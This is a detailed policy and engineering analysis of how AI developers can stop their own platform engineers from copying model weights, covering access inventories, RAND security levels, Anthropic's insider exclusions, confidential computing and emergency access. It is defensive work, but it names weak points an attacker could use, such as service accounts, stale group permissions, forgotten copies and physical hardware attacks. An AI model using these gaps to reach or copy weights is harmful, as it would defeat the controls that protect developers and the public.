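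Not all of the 70 people could take the weights alone. If the storage service accepted new code only after a second engineer had approved it, the 24 people added in the third row could not act alone, leaving 46. The 11 key administrators in the last row may have no way to get the files. If the inventory confirms this, the number falls to 35. The company has to manage the permissions of all 70 people, but it should worry about these 35 first.

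The same distinction affects what a developer tells a regulator. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies report approximately how many employees and contractors have each type of access, including access to the weights of retired but highly capable models. The company in the example could report 25 or 70 for its current model, depending on how it defined access. RAND recommends limiting how many people may have access, but such a limit would also do little if the company counted only its readers.

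### Errors that make the count too low

Even 70 could be an underestimate, because it is often hard to tell who can use the access on a permissions list. One reason is shared service accounts, which are logins for programs, such as a training job that has to write checkpoints. A service account appears on the list as a single entry, and someone counting people may skip it. The count should include everyone who can give the program instructions, change its code or use its credentials.

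Many people may be able to copy or move the weights. Poolside shares its training tools across the whole company, and any researcher can reproduce and adapt an earlier run. Someone from outside the core team ran the early stages of one model's later training without needing to coordinate with anyone. This speeds up research, but Poolside's report doesn't describe the permissions behind it. If a developer ran all its training jobs under one account with access to every checkpoint, everyone who could start a job would have indirect access to every model. AI agents that use an engineer's credentials also belong in the count.

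Groups cause a similar problem. Administrators usually grant permission to a group, which may contain other groups, so a list with three entries can cover dozens of people. Suppose a storage team gives the evaluation team's group access to the weights for a two-week project and nobody removes it. Everyone who later joins the evaluation team also gets access, probably without knowing it. Reviewers can fix this by expanding every group until only individual names remain, then asking each person's manager whether that person still needs access.

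Job titles won't reveal these leftover permissions. In its inference posting, Anthropic asks for people willing to "pick up slack, even if it goes outside your job description", and in its older posting for *Software Engineer, Research Infrastructure*, it said it had no boundaries between engineering and research. An engineer who helps another team for a month may need that team's permissions. Nothing breaks if the engineer keeps them afterward, so nobody has a pressing reason to withdraw them.

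Forgotten copies are harder to find, because the permissions on the main storage system don't apply to them. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" among the ways an attacker can bypass a security system. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this would probably become less common. In the checkpoint study by Wan and colleagues, ByteDance's users could choose where to save their checkpoints, including on local disks for debugging.

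Someone therefore has to search for copies that the official records don't show. Likely places include debugging machines, caches, old evaluation folders and backups of models that the company no longer offers. Each converted version should have its own inventory entry, because its permissions may differ from the original's. Deleting unnecessary copies as they turn up shortens the inventory. RAND considers it critical to bring all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems, since many other controls depend on it.

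A count that starts from a list of employees will miss contractors. RAND lists vendors with access to information among the routes to the weights, and the arrangement with Fireworks AI shows how close a vendor can get to them. A developer can ask a cloud provider or data centre operator which of its jobs come with any of the five powers and roughly how many people do those jobs. If it doesn't get a precise answer, it should enter "unknown" in the table, because the next reader will take a blank cell to mean zero.

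### Who should do the counting

Platform engineers know the systems best, so the inventory can't be done well without them. But if they compiled it alone, the people being checked would be keeping the records, as Smirnov did with the uranium accounts at Luch. Someone from outside the platform and identity teams should lead the work, taking the permissions directly from each system and asking engineers to explain what the settings mean. That person can check the inventory by tracing where a few recent checkpoints went. A copy that the inventory doesn't list suggests that it is missing a stage, and probably some of the people with access.

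The answers will go out of date quickly. A new cloud provider, a reorganization or a hurried repair can each increase the number of people able to copy or move the weights, so a developer should repeat the count regularly and after any such change.

The finished inventory is sensitive because it shows which jobs have the most power over the weights. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies report on insider threats to regulators in a confidential annex, because the details could help a malicious insider. Similar caution makes sense inside the company, where engineers can check and correct the entries for their own jobs without seeing everyone else's.

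## Deciding whether trusted engineers are a threat to defend against

Once a developer knows who could copy or move the weights, it has to decide whether its defences must work against those people. It records this decision in its written security goal, the counterpart of a nuclear plant's design basis threat.

A developer that needs to stop only outsiders can concentrate on patching software and protecting its logins and networks, and its engineers can keep handling checkpoints much as before. To stop the engineers themselves, it also has to limit what their credentials allow, which changes how they work.

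### Insiders in RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 study set out five security levels, each a list of measures against more capable attackers than the last. Level 2 is roughly good industry practice, applied thoroughly. RAND left insiders out of the threats level 2 covers, though it called them "one of the biggest risks" for a system at that level. A developer could therefore meet level 2 and still lose its weights to one storage engineer.

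RAND's level 3 covers insiders, along with criminal hacking groups, well-funded terrorist organizations and industrial spies. RAND grouped these attackers because it judged that defending against each takes a similar investment. The measures needed against each only partly overlap, so level 3 includes them all. For insiders, the most important measures are reducing the number of people with access to the weights, providing software that lets people use the weights without being able to copy them easily, and having two independent layers of defence.

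RAND's example of an insider at level 3 is a disgruntled employee. An engineer working for a foreign intelligence agency may have the agency's tools and advice as well as a login. RAND expects only systems at level 4 or above to withstand most operations by leading state groups, and only systems at level 5 to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. In 2024 it considered level 5 unachievable. A developer that promises to defend against insiders therefore has to specify whether that includes engineers working for a state.

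RAND offers the levels as a "rough tool" and accepts that the best arrangement for a particular company may differ. The experts it consulted largely agreed about level 2 but disagreed about some details of level 3. Some also insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access to them falls sharply, perhaps to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

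### Anthropic's "basic" and "sophisticated" insiders

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models, set out which attackers the company aimed to defend against. Before 2026 the policy sorted protections into AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, included a security standard meant to make the company "highly protected" against most attackers' attempts to steal weights.

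Anthropic narrowed that standard in version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025. Until then, according to its policy page, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded every state-compromised insider and every "sophisticated" one. The revision, which Anthropic called minor, changed only a footnote. Later that month, the company applied ASL-3 to a model for the first time, Claude Opus 4.

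Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders and put sophisticated insiders out of scope. Habryka quotes the definitions of both terms in a critical post on the online forum LessWrong. A basic insider has no "persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights", while a sophisticated insider has persistent access or can request time-limited access.

The term "sophisticated" is misleading here because the definition depends on access, not skill. A new graduate in their first week on the storage team is a sophisticated insider, while a former hacker in the legal department who has no way to request access to the clusters is a basic one.

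Most platform engineers are sophisticated insiders by this definition. Cluster operations, storage, ML platform and release engineers all work on systems that process weights, so the standard excludes them from its scope. It also excludes identity engineers if they can request access to those systems, for example to make a repair. Whether it excludes networking and logging staff depends on which machines they can log in to. The employees still in scope are mostly those whose jobs give them little opportunity to copy the weights.

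In its October 2024 plans for ASL-3, Anthropic proposed to replace persistent, high-privilege access to the weights with temporary access, granted with an employee's approval. This could make theft by engineers much harder, since they could no longer take a copy at any moment. But anyone who can request temporary access still counts as a sophisticated insider, so the change wouldn't extend the standard to any more engineers.

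The number of people excluded depends on whether "access to systems" means access to the machines or permission to read the weights on them. In the earlier example of 70 people with some power over the weights, 25 could read them, and at least another 24 could deploy code to the storage service. If access to the machines is enough, the standard excludes at least 49 of the 70. If only permission to read the weights counts, it excludes the 25 readers and anyone who can request that permission.

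### The dispute on LessWrong

Anthropic's policy listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers the company would withstand, and its models run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka argued that an espionage team at one of those companies, with an executive's backing, could get physical access to the machines and extract the weights, which would mean Anthropic was breaking its own policy. Habryka put the chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at only about 6%, but pointed out that the policy made no exception for unlikely attackers.

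Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in cloud environments as it did everywhere else. Clinton and a colleague also argued that, under the May 2025 change, people with access at a cloud provider could also be insiders, so the threat was out of scope.

Habryka objected that readers would take "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. He estimated that the company's broader meaning covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others he had asked had expected 50 to 100. Clinton's colleague doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights, and thought that most of the people covered worked at Anthropic. The colleague then acknowledged that they had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights themselves. Even after asking around, the colleague didn't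 know why the policy was worded differently.

The narrower reading excluded fewer people but brought back the original complaint. A data centre executive without authorized access to the weights would no longer count as a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate espionage would apply to a team sent by that executive. Another commenter argued that Amazon's hardware prevents its staff from accessing customers' data. Habryka answered that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long history of defeating its protections, and the two sides did not reach agreement.

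The exchange shows a practical fault in the definition, which nobody can apply until someone lists the systems and the people who can reach them. An inventory that included jobs at the cloud providers would have let Anthropic count the people it was excluding before it published the footnote. The exchange doesn't establish that anyone at a cloud provider could have taken the weights.

### Anthropic's policy after the 2026 rewrite

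Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The research organization GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had committed to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations go much further on insiders than ASL-3 did. They are strictest when AI can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself. At that point, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that even malicious employees with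 the highest levels of access won't gain significant help in causing a catastrophe.

Anthropic expects this to require controls or monitoring for everyone up to the chief executive and the "most privileged technical employees", who would presumably include some platform engineers. The recommendation deals mainly with misuse of models inside the company and doesn't specifically mention insiders stealing weights. But internal restrictions don't apply to a stolen copy run elsewhere, so a developer could hardly make the argument if its engineers could easily steal the weights.

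Anthropic promises less in its plan for itself, saying it will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and fund ambitious security research. It also aims to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for problems, including "concerning behavior by insiders". That could greatly increase the chance of identifying a thief, but it would do less to stop an engineer who had already decided to flee.

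Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, its periodic account of the dangers its models pose, still put sophisticated insiders outside the scope of ASL-3, according to a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, currently met the standard of stopping sophisticated insiders and the most advanced state attackers. Anthropic's judgment of its rivals is no substitute for reading what each has promised, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind set the scope of their own policies.

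The strictest recommendations may already be relevant. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November securities filing in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and did not consider its newest released model to have crossed the threshold.

Anthropic recommends that the industry defend against its most privileged engineers once the threshold is met, but Anthropic has not unconditionally promised to do so alone. It has promised to hold itself to a similar standard, delaying development if necessary, in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a comparable model.

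A voluntary policy also doesn't determine what the law requires. Anthropic covers laws such as California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents. The law could still require a developer to protect the weights from an engineer whom ASL-3 excludes from its scope, so a developer needs to check the statutes before adopting a similar exclusion.

### The case for excluding them

A developer that claims it can stop its own administrators when it can't is misleading its customers and regulators. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, requiring ASL-3 to defend against platform engineers could also have forced the company to pause development or break its commitment, if it had needed ASL-3 for a model and could not protect the weights from those engineers.

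On LessWrong, Clinton's colleague gave two more reasons. A developer already has selfish reasons to keep the group with access small and well vetted, so a public commitment adds relatively little. And at the capability level in question, the colleague worried mainly about individuals and small terrorist groups, and a defence against opportunistic theft would stop most of them.

The first reason is only partly convincing. A developer has a strong interest in avoiding its own commercial losses, but much of the harm from a stolen model could fall on other people. The second was reasonable for the models of the time, and the colleague accepted that it might not hold for more capable ones. Anthropic's recommendations now call for protection against well-resourced attackers as models improve.

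A developer that excludes platform engineers from a security promise should say so in the same sentence as the promise, so that readers aren't misled. Anthropic listed "internal employees" among the attackers that ASL-3 covered, but used a footnote to exclude the employees who could most easily take the weights. Someone who read only the list would have thought the company was promising much more than it was.

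### The case for including them

Platform engineers have the shortest route to the weights. An outsider has to break in, find the weights and gain permission to copy them, while a storage engineer may not need to do any of this. If a security goal leaves out storage engineers, most of the security budget goes to defending the longer routes.

Excluding platform engineers from the threat model also weakens the defence against outsiders. One commenter on LessWrong doubted that a company could be highly protected against organized criminals if it excluded many of its technical staff, because criminals commonly hack an insider and use that person's access. RAND notes that reducing the risk from insiders also reduces the risk from attackers who pose as them. This is the best reason to include platform engineers, because it applies even if all of them are honest.

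Treating trusted engineers as a possible threat has a cost, which depends mostly on how many people the controls slow down. If the controls take 2% of the working time of the 70 people in the example, and each person costs the company $1 million a year, the controls cost $1.4 million a year. If a theft would cost the company $300 million, the controls would pay for themselves if they cut the annual chance of a theft by about half a percentage point.

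If the developer designs the controls badly and they take 5% of the time of 1,000 engineers and researchers, the cost rises to $50 million a year. The controls would then have to cut the annual chance of theft by almost 17 percentage points to pay for themselves. Few companies would believe their risk was high enough for that. Both calculations leave out harm to the public, which would justify spending more.

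The experts who told RAND that deep cuts in access were infeasible may have been imagining something like removing engineers' permissions without redesigning their tools. RAND thinks developers can ease the conflict considerably by giving people restricted ways to use the weights, so that they can keep working but can't copy the files. If that is right, defending against platform engineers is practical for a developer that redesigns their tools, but much less so if it only takes away their permissions.

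### Writing the goal

A developer can design defences against platform engineers without promising the public that those defences will always work. Anthropic already does some of this. When it introduced ASL-3, it required two people to authorize access to the weights and began limiting how much data could leave the systems that hold them. It also promised to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders. These controls constrain even the engineers whom the standard excludes from the threats it covers, but the standard doesn't require evidence that the controls would stop such an engineer.

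The goal should name jobs, including those at cloud providers, and avoid labels such as "sophisticated". It should also separate attackers the developer intends to stop from those it can only hinder. A reasonable first version might be:

| Attacker | What the developer aims to do |
|---|---|
| One platform engineer acting alone | Prevent the theft of a usable copy |
| An outsider using that engineer's account | Prevent the theft of a usable copy |
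| Two platform engineers working together | Detect the copying in time to interrupt it |
| A platform engineer with a state's help | Make theft slower and riskier, without claiming to prevent it |

Many of the same controls are needed against the attackers in the first two rows, since both start with the same permissions. The engineer in the first row is harder to stop in one respect, because they can also use their personal hardware key, which an outsider may lack. A developer that can't yet stop the engineer should keep that row in its goal and record that it is failing to meet it. Removing the row would make the results look better without making the engineer any less able to take the weights.

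## Running clusters and deployments without direct access to the weights

To stop platform engineers from taking a usable copy of the weights, a developer can start by changing the engineers' tools. Most infrastructure work requires a machine to load, move or delete the weights, but seldom requires a person to open the files. If engineers instruct a program that handles the files for them, the developer can remove their permission to read the weights and still expect them to keep the clusters running.

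From its third security level upward, RAND requires that even authorized users have no ordinary read access to any copy of the weights, because anyone who can read a file can easily copy it.

### RAND's three permitted interfaces

RAND suggests three interfaces that make copying difficult, and a security team may reject some or add others. The narrowest is a set of functions that the team has reviewed and certified as hard to misuse, and the weights stay on the server while these functions run. A public service needs only one function, which takes text and returns the model's answer. For fine-tuning, RAND proposes two more functions, open only to trusted researchers. One runs an input through the model and returns the result from its final layer. The other takes an error signal at the final layer and traces it back through the model to the input.

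The review has to cover what a function could reveal over many uses. RAND would not accept a function that returned a single weight, because someone could call it repeatedly until they had all the weights.

Some researchers need to run code that nobody has reviewed. RAND would let them run any code on a secure server, provided that the server's output is tightly limited, for example to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. In its example, researchers upload code and data through one connection and get results through another that carries at most 400 kilobytes an hour, which is plenty for test scores and error messages.

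For the most flexible work, RAND proposes an isolated room or network. Engineers there can run any code and read unlimited output on machines with no outside connections, but no storage device may enter or leave the room. The method assumes that people can't carry much away in their heads or on paper. RAND considers it promising but expensive and hard to scale, and warns that it may become harder to be sure nobody is carrying a digital device.

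An isolated room would suit an engineer who is examining a damaged checkpoint and can probably wait a day to get in. It would hardly help an engineer repairing a live service, because the service has to stay on the network. Platform engineers therefore depend mostly on reviewed functions, which a developer has to build around their tasks.

### How many people may use each interface

RAND also proposes ceilings on the number of people with each kind of access:

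- 100 people who can run any code with capped output
- 50 people who can work directly with the weights on an isolated network
- 20 people who can make copies of the weights

RAND's experts disagreed about cutting access to the low tens of people, and these ceilings fall between the two sides. Only the ceiling on copying comes close to the low tens. If the groups did not overlap, RAND's limits would allow 170 people some form of access beyond the reviewed functions.

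The two sides may partly have meant different things by "access". Twenty people who can copy the weights are a much greater danger than twenty who can get 400 kilobytes an hour out of a server. A developer can therefore limit the number who can copy the weights to 20 or fewer before deciding how many researchers may run experiments. The sceptics have a stronger case against cutting all access that far. Thiergart argued that the extreme compartmentalization of information typical of US insider-threat programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, though that argument was about information in general.

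The developer in the earlier example had 25 people who could read the weights. That is below RAND's ceiling of 50 for direct access, but if those people opened the files from ordinary networked machines, all 25 could make copies, which would exceed the limit of 20 for copying. The developer would then have to move their work to an isolated network or give them a more limited interface. RAND's figures are round numbers, so having 22 people able to copy the weights wouldn't by itself make a developer unsafe, but it should be able to explain why it needs the extra two.

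### Automated operations and safe proxies

Google has published the fullest account of how a large company can run its systems without letting engineers log in to them freely. It used to administer its machines through SSH, a program for logging in to a remote computer and typing commands. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) gives two reasons for changing this: an engineer might shut down the wrong cluster through a typo, or might disrupt a service maliciously. Under the approach it describes, each change is made by automation, checked beforehand by software, or made by an engineer through an emergency route that leaves a record.

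*How Google protects its production services* describes how Google had limited its engineers' access to production by 2024. Teams with predictable tasks use narrow functions that each do one job. Teams that can't predict which commands they will need use a safe proxy, a program that controls which commands reach the machine. A few teams that work on low-level infrastructure can still log in to machines, but only with someone else's approval.

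The 2020 book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, in which Google engineers describe the company's methods, explains one such proxy. An engineer who wants to stop a job types the usual command with the proxy's name in front of it. The proxy then:

1. records the request
2. checks that the engineer belongs to a group allowed to make it
3. waits for another person's approval if the command is sensitive
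4. runs the command and returns the output

Except in an emergency, the server accepts administrative commands only from the proxy. The proxy also passes on the engineer's identity, so the record shows who made the request. This helps deter an insider who fears being identified.

A proxy protects the weights only if its list of allowed commands is well chosen. If it accepted a copy command with any destination, it would be little better than giving the engineer a login. It should accept "copy this checkpoint to site B" only if site B is on a list the engineer can't edit. It also has to limit its output, or an engineer could use it to read the weights.

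Someone other than the platform team should run the proxy, because the proxy exists to restrict that team. At Google, a security team runs the proxy that replaces SSH.

Google lists several drawbacks of proxies, including maintenance, mistakes in the access rules, and resistance from engineers who prefer to connect directly. If the proxy fails, nobody can do routine work, so Google runs several copies of it. But Google also estimated that its whole approach could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages it evaluated, so a developer may be able to justify some of the expense on reliability alone.

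This is Google's description of its own practice, and it covers production services in general, not model weights specifically. Google also says that some services need more time to adopt the latest controls. The description is still good evidence that engineers can run very large systems this way. A younger company could start with the few commands its engineers use most.

Automation matters as much as the proxy, because people can't approve every routine action. If each of ByteDance's 9,582 deliberate restarts in three months had waited 15 minutes for approval, the jobs would have lost almost 2,400 hours in total. A restart that uses approved software and an existing checkpoint should need no approval.

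### Temporary access

Some tasks will need more access than the tools provide. RAND's third level allows no persistent access, so people have to renew their permissions periodically. Google goes further for sensitive roles. Eligible engineers get a role's permissions only after they request them, give a reason and get another person's approval. These permissions typically last less than a day.

Suppose the 25 readers in the earlier example have standing access. Over a 168-hour week, they hold the permission for 4,200 person-hours. If the developer replaces standing access with ten four-hour grants that week, the total falls to 40 person-hours, less than 1% of the original. Someone who steals an engineer's account at a random moment then probably can't use it to open the weights.

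Temporary access protects less against the engineers themselves, because they can choose when to request it. An engineer with a real reason to open a checkpoint could copy it while the access lasted. But the theft would then coincide with a request that named the engineer and that a colleague had seen. In *Design for Least Privilege*, another chapter of the Google book, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues add that temporary access lets auditors see exactly who had access at any time. It also shows developers which tasks still lack a proper tool.

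The developer has to make sure access ends when a grant expires. The system should close any open session and cancel any passwords or keys it issued for the task. It should also refuse automatic renewal, which would turn a series of temporary grants into standing access.

Service accounts usually need permanent access to the weights, because a training job may save a checkpoint at any hour. Limiting engineers to temporary access therefore achieves little if they can log in as the job's service account or change the job's code without review.

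### Keys in one team and files in another

RAND's second security level already requires a developer to encrypt stored weights and keep the decryption keys in a key management system. If the storage team also administers that system, encryption does little to stop its members from stealing the weights. The developer should give the keys to a separate team that can't read or copy the encrypted files.

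A storage engineer can then replicate, move and delete checkpoints without being able to decrypt them, while a key administrator controls decryption but has no access to the checkpoints. In the earlier example, 15 people could administer the keys, and at least four of them also belonged to another group with power over the weights. The developer should start by removing each of those four from one group or the other.

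The key management system should release keys only to machines and programs, never to people. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes a similar arrangement for passwords and other secrets, which only authorized users and programs can retrieve. For the keys that protect weights, the developer could authorize no users at all. An engineer who starts an inference server would never handle its key, because the server would request it directly.

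Changing the rules on which machines may receive a key is as powerful as holding the key. A key administrator and a storage engineer could together defeat the separation if one approved an unsafe machine and the other sent the files there. Rule changes therefore need approval from someone outside both teams.

Separation also makes it easier to lose the weights by accident, because losing the key makes every copy encrypted with it useless. Despite that risk, RAND's fifth level forbids any way of recovering a lost key. Below that level, most developers would probably keep a recovery key, since a leading model costs so much to train. They could split it among people in different departments so that no one could use it alone.

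An inference server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so its memory holds both the weights and the key. Anyone with full control of the machine may be able to read that memory. Dividing control of the files and the key between separate teams can't prevent this, which is why RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured a hardware solution called confidential computing.

### Confidential computing on AI chips in 2026

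On an ordinary server, the administrator controls the host software, which manages everything else on the machine and can read its memory. In confidential computing, the processor creates a protected area called a trusted execution environment and encrypts that area's memory with a key the host software never receives. The administrator can start the protected program, stop it or move it to another machine, but can't read its data.

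AI models run mostly on GPUs, so the protection has to extend to them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that NVIDIA's version encrypts data travelling between the CPU and the GPU, because an administrator or intruder might be able to monitor that connection. The two chips agree on secret keys when they start up.

A developer also needs to know that a machine is running the protected software before sending it anything valuable. In a process called attestation, the hardware produces a signed statement of what software it has loaded. In a reference design from NVIDIA, a separate service checks this statement before releasing the key that decrypts the model. Attestation would let the key team set a rule that only machines running approved software may decrypt the weights.

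Confidential computing has improved a lot since 2024, when RAND described it as not yet ready for production. NVIDIA's Hopper-generation H100 left the GPU's memory and the links between GPUs unencrypted. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. NVIDIA supports confidential computing across up to eight Blackwell GPUs in one server. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a full-rack system NVIDIA announced in January 2026, extends it to 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

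Running a finished model under confidential computing is now only slightly slower if the software is set up for it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same server with the protection on and off. Well-configured inference slowed by about 1% to 3%, but some standard software slowed by 30% to 40% because nobody had adapted it. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in a low figure. So does NVIDIA, which claims up to 98% of normal speed. The benchmark is more credible because it tested the same server both ways and reported unfavourable results. It did not test security.

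Training is harder. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential computing made training on eight GPUs take 10% to 13% longer with a common number format and 24% longer with a more compact one. A 10% to 13% slowdown would add $10 million to $13 million to a training run that cost $100 million in computing time. A leading model also needs thousands of GPUs in many machines. On Asad and Grunseid's system, confidential computing blocked the fast, direct route for exchanging data between GPUs in different machines, and they did not measure how much the slower route would delay training. At the Confidential Computing Summit in June 2026, NVIDIA presented a solution for several machines but still listed verifying a whole rack as a challenge.

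In late 2026, a developer could reasonably expect to use confidential computing for inference on recent NVIDIA hardware, but should treat protected training across a large cluster as a project with uncertain costs. Support also varies between manufacturers, and Google's own AI chips did not yet have it when elsiejang1 surveyed the field in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. Several leading companies run their models on more than one type of chip, so a thief would need to steal only the least protected copy.

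Even where confidential computing works, it protects the weights much less from ML platform engineers, who write the software inside the protected area, than from cluster operations staff and cloud providers' administrators, who control machines from outside it. RAND therefore requires the protected area to run only audited, signed code that can output only the model's answers. Anyone who can approve new code or change the list of approved software still has as much power over the weights as before.

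People who can touch the hardware are another concern. SecurityWeek describes TEE.fail, an attack academic researchers developed against the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. It can also undermine NVIDIA's GPU protection, which depends on those processors. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so a platform engineer working remotely couldn't use it alone, but a data centre technician might. The developer still needs locked racks and escorts for maintenance.

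Gu and colleagues point out that much of NVIDIA's design is secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to check. The technology keeps data secret but doesn't protect availability, so an administrator can still shut the machine down. This limitation is useful to the engineers who run the service, since they can restart a machine whose memory they can't read.

### Four routine tasks

A developer can test whether these measures are practical by working through the jobs its engineers do most often. The designs below combine the measures already described, and each company would have to adapt them to its own systems.

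When a training run fails, the engineer opens a status page that shows which machines stopped, how far training had progressed and which checkpoints are complete. The engineer picks a checkpoint by name and restarts the run. The tool removes the faulty machine, checks the replacement and lets the job's own account load the checkpoint, so the engineer never receives a path to the file. If the engineer also wants to change the training code, the tool should accept only a reviewed version, because new code could do anything with the weights.

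Engineers may still ask to open a checkpoint that won't load. They can get most of their answers from a reviewed function that reports whether any part is missing, whether the file matches its fingerprint, and which layers contain invalid numbers. The run can also go back to an earlier checkpoint, though this repeats some training. If neither is enough, the engineer can examine the file on the isolated network. The tool should also erase the faulty machine's disk before a repair team gets it, or destroy the key if the disk is too damaged to erase.

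To copy a checkpoint to a new site, a storage engineer picks the checkpoint and a destination from an approved list. The two storage systems exchange the encrypted file directly, so it never passes through the engineer's computer. The engineer sees the transfer's progress and whether the fingerprints match at the end. The tool adds the new copy to the developer's records, and the key team separately decides whether machines at the new site may decrypt it.

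Most requests for direct access during replication come while a site is still being set up, when its network is unreliable or the copying tool doesn't yet support its storage. An engineer might propose moving the files by hand. The developer can allow the transfer of encrypted files, on disks if necessary, but should withhold the keys until the site has passed its checks. RAND requires several people to approve each new full copy, including an executive such as the head of security. A cautious developer would count everyone who can start a replication or add a destination to the list towards RAND's limit of 20.

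A crashing inference server is the hardest of the four, because engineers often diagnose a crash by looking at what was in memory, which includes the weights. The tool should take the server out of service and collect a report containing the error message, software versions, memory use and the list of functions that were running. The report should leave out the contents of memory, and the server should be set never to save them to an ordinary disk. The engineer can then try to reproduce the crash on a test server loaded with random numbers in place of the real weights.

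Some faults appear only with the real model. For those, the engineer can run diagnostic code on a server with capped output, which is slow but allows almost any test. Confidential computing makes this harder. Asad and Grunseid found that it turns off detailed GPU profiling and timing so that those tools can't leak protected data. Engineers must then take measurements from outside the GPU or reproduce the fault on an unprotected machine without the real weights. A developer should expect some crashes to take days longer to explain, and should practise rolling back to the previous version while the investigation continues.

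Releasing a new version requires the least access. The release engineer sees the version's name, its test results, the share of servers using it and their error rates, and can continue, pause or reverse the release. The pipeline builds the serving software from reviewed code and deploys it to a few servers first. Each server fetches the encrypted weights itself and receives the key after proving which software it is running. Google already requires most of its production software to come from reviewed code in a trusted source.

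When a release needs the weights in a new form, for instance because the developer is moving to another type of chip, an engineer may want to write a quick conversion program and run it directly on the files. The developer can instead run that program on the isolated network, or have the serving software rearrange the weights as it loads them, as ByteDance's newer checkpoint software does. An outside company's servers are a bigger problem, because RAND's third level allows no third-party service to have access to the weights. The arrangement in which Fireworks AI received updates to Cursor's model does not appear to meet that requirement.

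Direct access remains useful for all four kinds of task, but mostly for unusual faults and new systems. If the tools handled 95% of 200 tasks a week, only ten would need direct access, few enough to grant it temporarily and review each case closely. If the tools handled only 50%, 100 tasks a week would need it, and engineers would soon ask to have their standing access back.

### Emergency access

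Tools can fail, and so can the system that checks permissions. If a bad update locks everyone out, engineers need emergency access, or "break-glass", that doesn't depend on the broken system. A developer that doesn't provide it will probably end up with an unofficial route, such as an old administrator's password that several people remember. Emergency access should therefore be part of the design from the start.

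Barrett and colleagues advise restricting it to the team responsible for keeping the service running, and monitoring every use closely. For access that bypasses the normal network checks, they recommend specific rooms with extra physical security. Teams should also test it regularly, because an emergency route that nobody has tried may not work. For weights, a developer could start with these rules:

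| Question | Starting rule |
|---|---|
| Who may invoke it? | An engineer on call for the affected service, with a second person's approval |
| What does it grant? | Control of the affected machines and settings, but no decryption keys and no power over the logs |
| When does it expire? | After two hours, unless the engineer makes a new request |
| Who gets an alert at once? | The security team and the head of the affected service |
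| Who reviews it afterwards? | A teammate who wasn't involved and a member of the security team, within two working days |

The most important control on emergency access is the limit on what it grants. During an outage, engineers usually need to restart machines, restore an earlier version or redirect users, none of which requires reading the weights. A developer can therefore give engineers broad powers over the service in an emergency and still withhold the keys that decrypt the weights. The exception is a failure of the key system itself, which should have a separate procedure and a small group of people assigned to handle it.

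Requiring a second person's approval is practical even in an emergency. Google requires it for its most critical services, and for sensitive ones the request must also refer to an emergency in progress. Google makes one exception, for when nobody can get in by the normal route. One engineer may then act alone, using keys that Google stores offline on tamper-resistant hardware, and the system records the complete session. If an AI developer copied this exception, one engineer could reach readable weights alone unless those keys gave no access to them.

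The alert has to go through a system that the on-call engineer can't switch off. It should go out when access begins, since a review two days later would be too late to stop a theft. Reviewers also shouldn't rely too heavily on session recordings. Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can get round many such recordings, and that even a complete one may be hard to interpret.

They favour review by teammates, who know the work well enough to notice when a colleague keeps using emergency access to reach something they don't need. But teammates may be the engineer's friends, or may want the same leniency when their own access is reviewed. Adding someone from security brings in a reviewer who doesn't depend on the team's goodwill. After the review, the developer should confirm all temporary changes have been reversed and replace any passwords or keys the engineer saw.

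Frequent use can turn emergency access back into standing access. If a team uses one two-hour grant a month, someone holds the emergency powers about 0.3% of the time, compared with half the time if it uses six a day, one after another. Alerts become routine and reviewers start approving requests without looking, so a dishonest request no longer stands out. Barrett and colleagues also describe emergency access becoming an everyday occurrence and losing its urgency.

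Asking engineers for restraint seldom fixes this, because they usually use emergency access to get necessary work done. Google audits each grant for its most sensitive roles partly to learn which tool would have made the grant unnecessary. An AI developer could similarly require its platform team to build a normal tool whenever engineers use emergency access for the same reason three times in a quarter. A manager should also watch the total number of emergency uses, since a sudden rise may mean a tool has broken or permissions are too tight.

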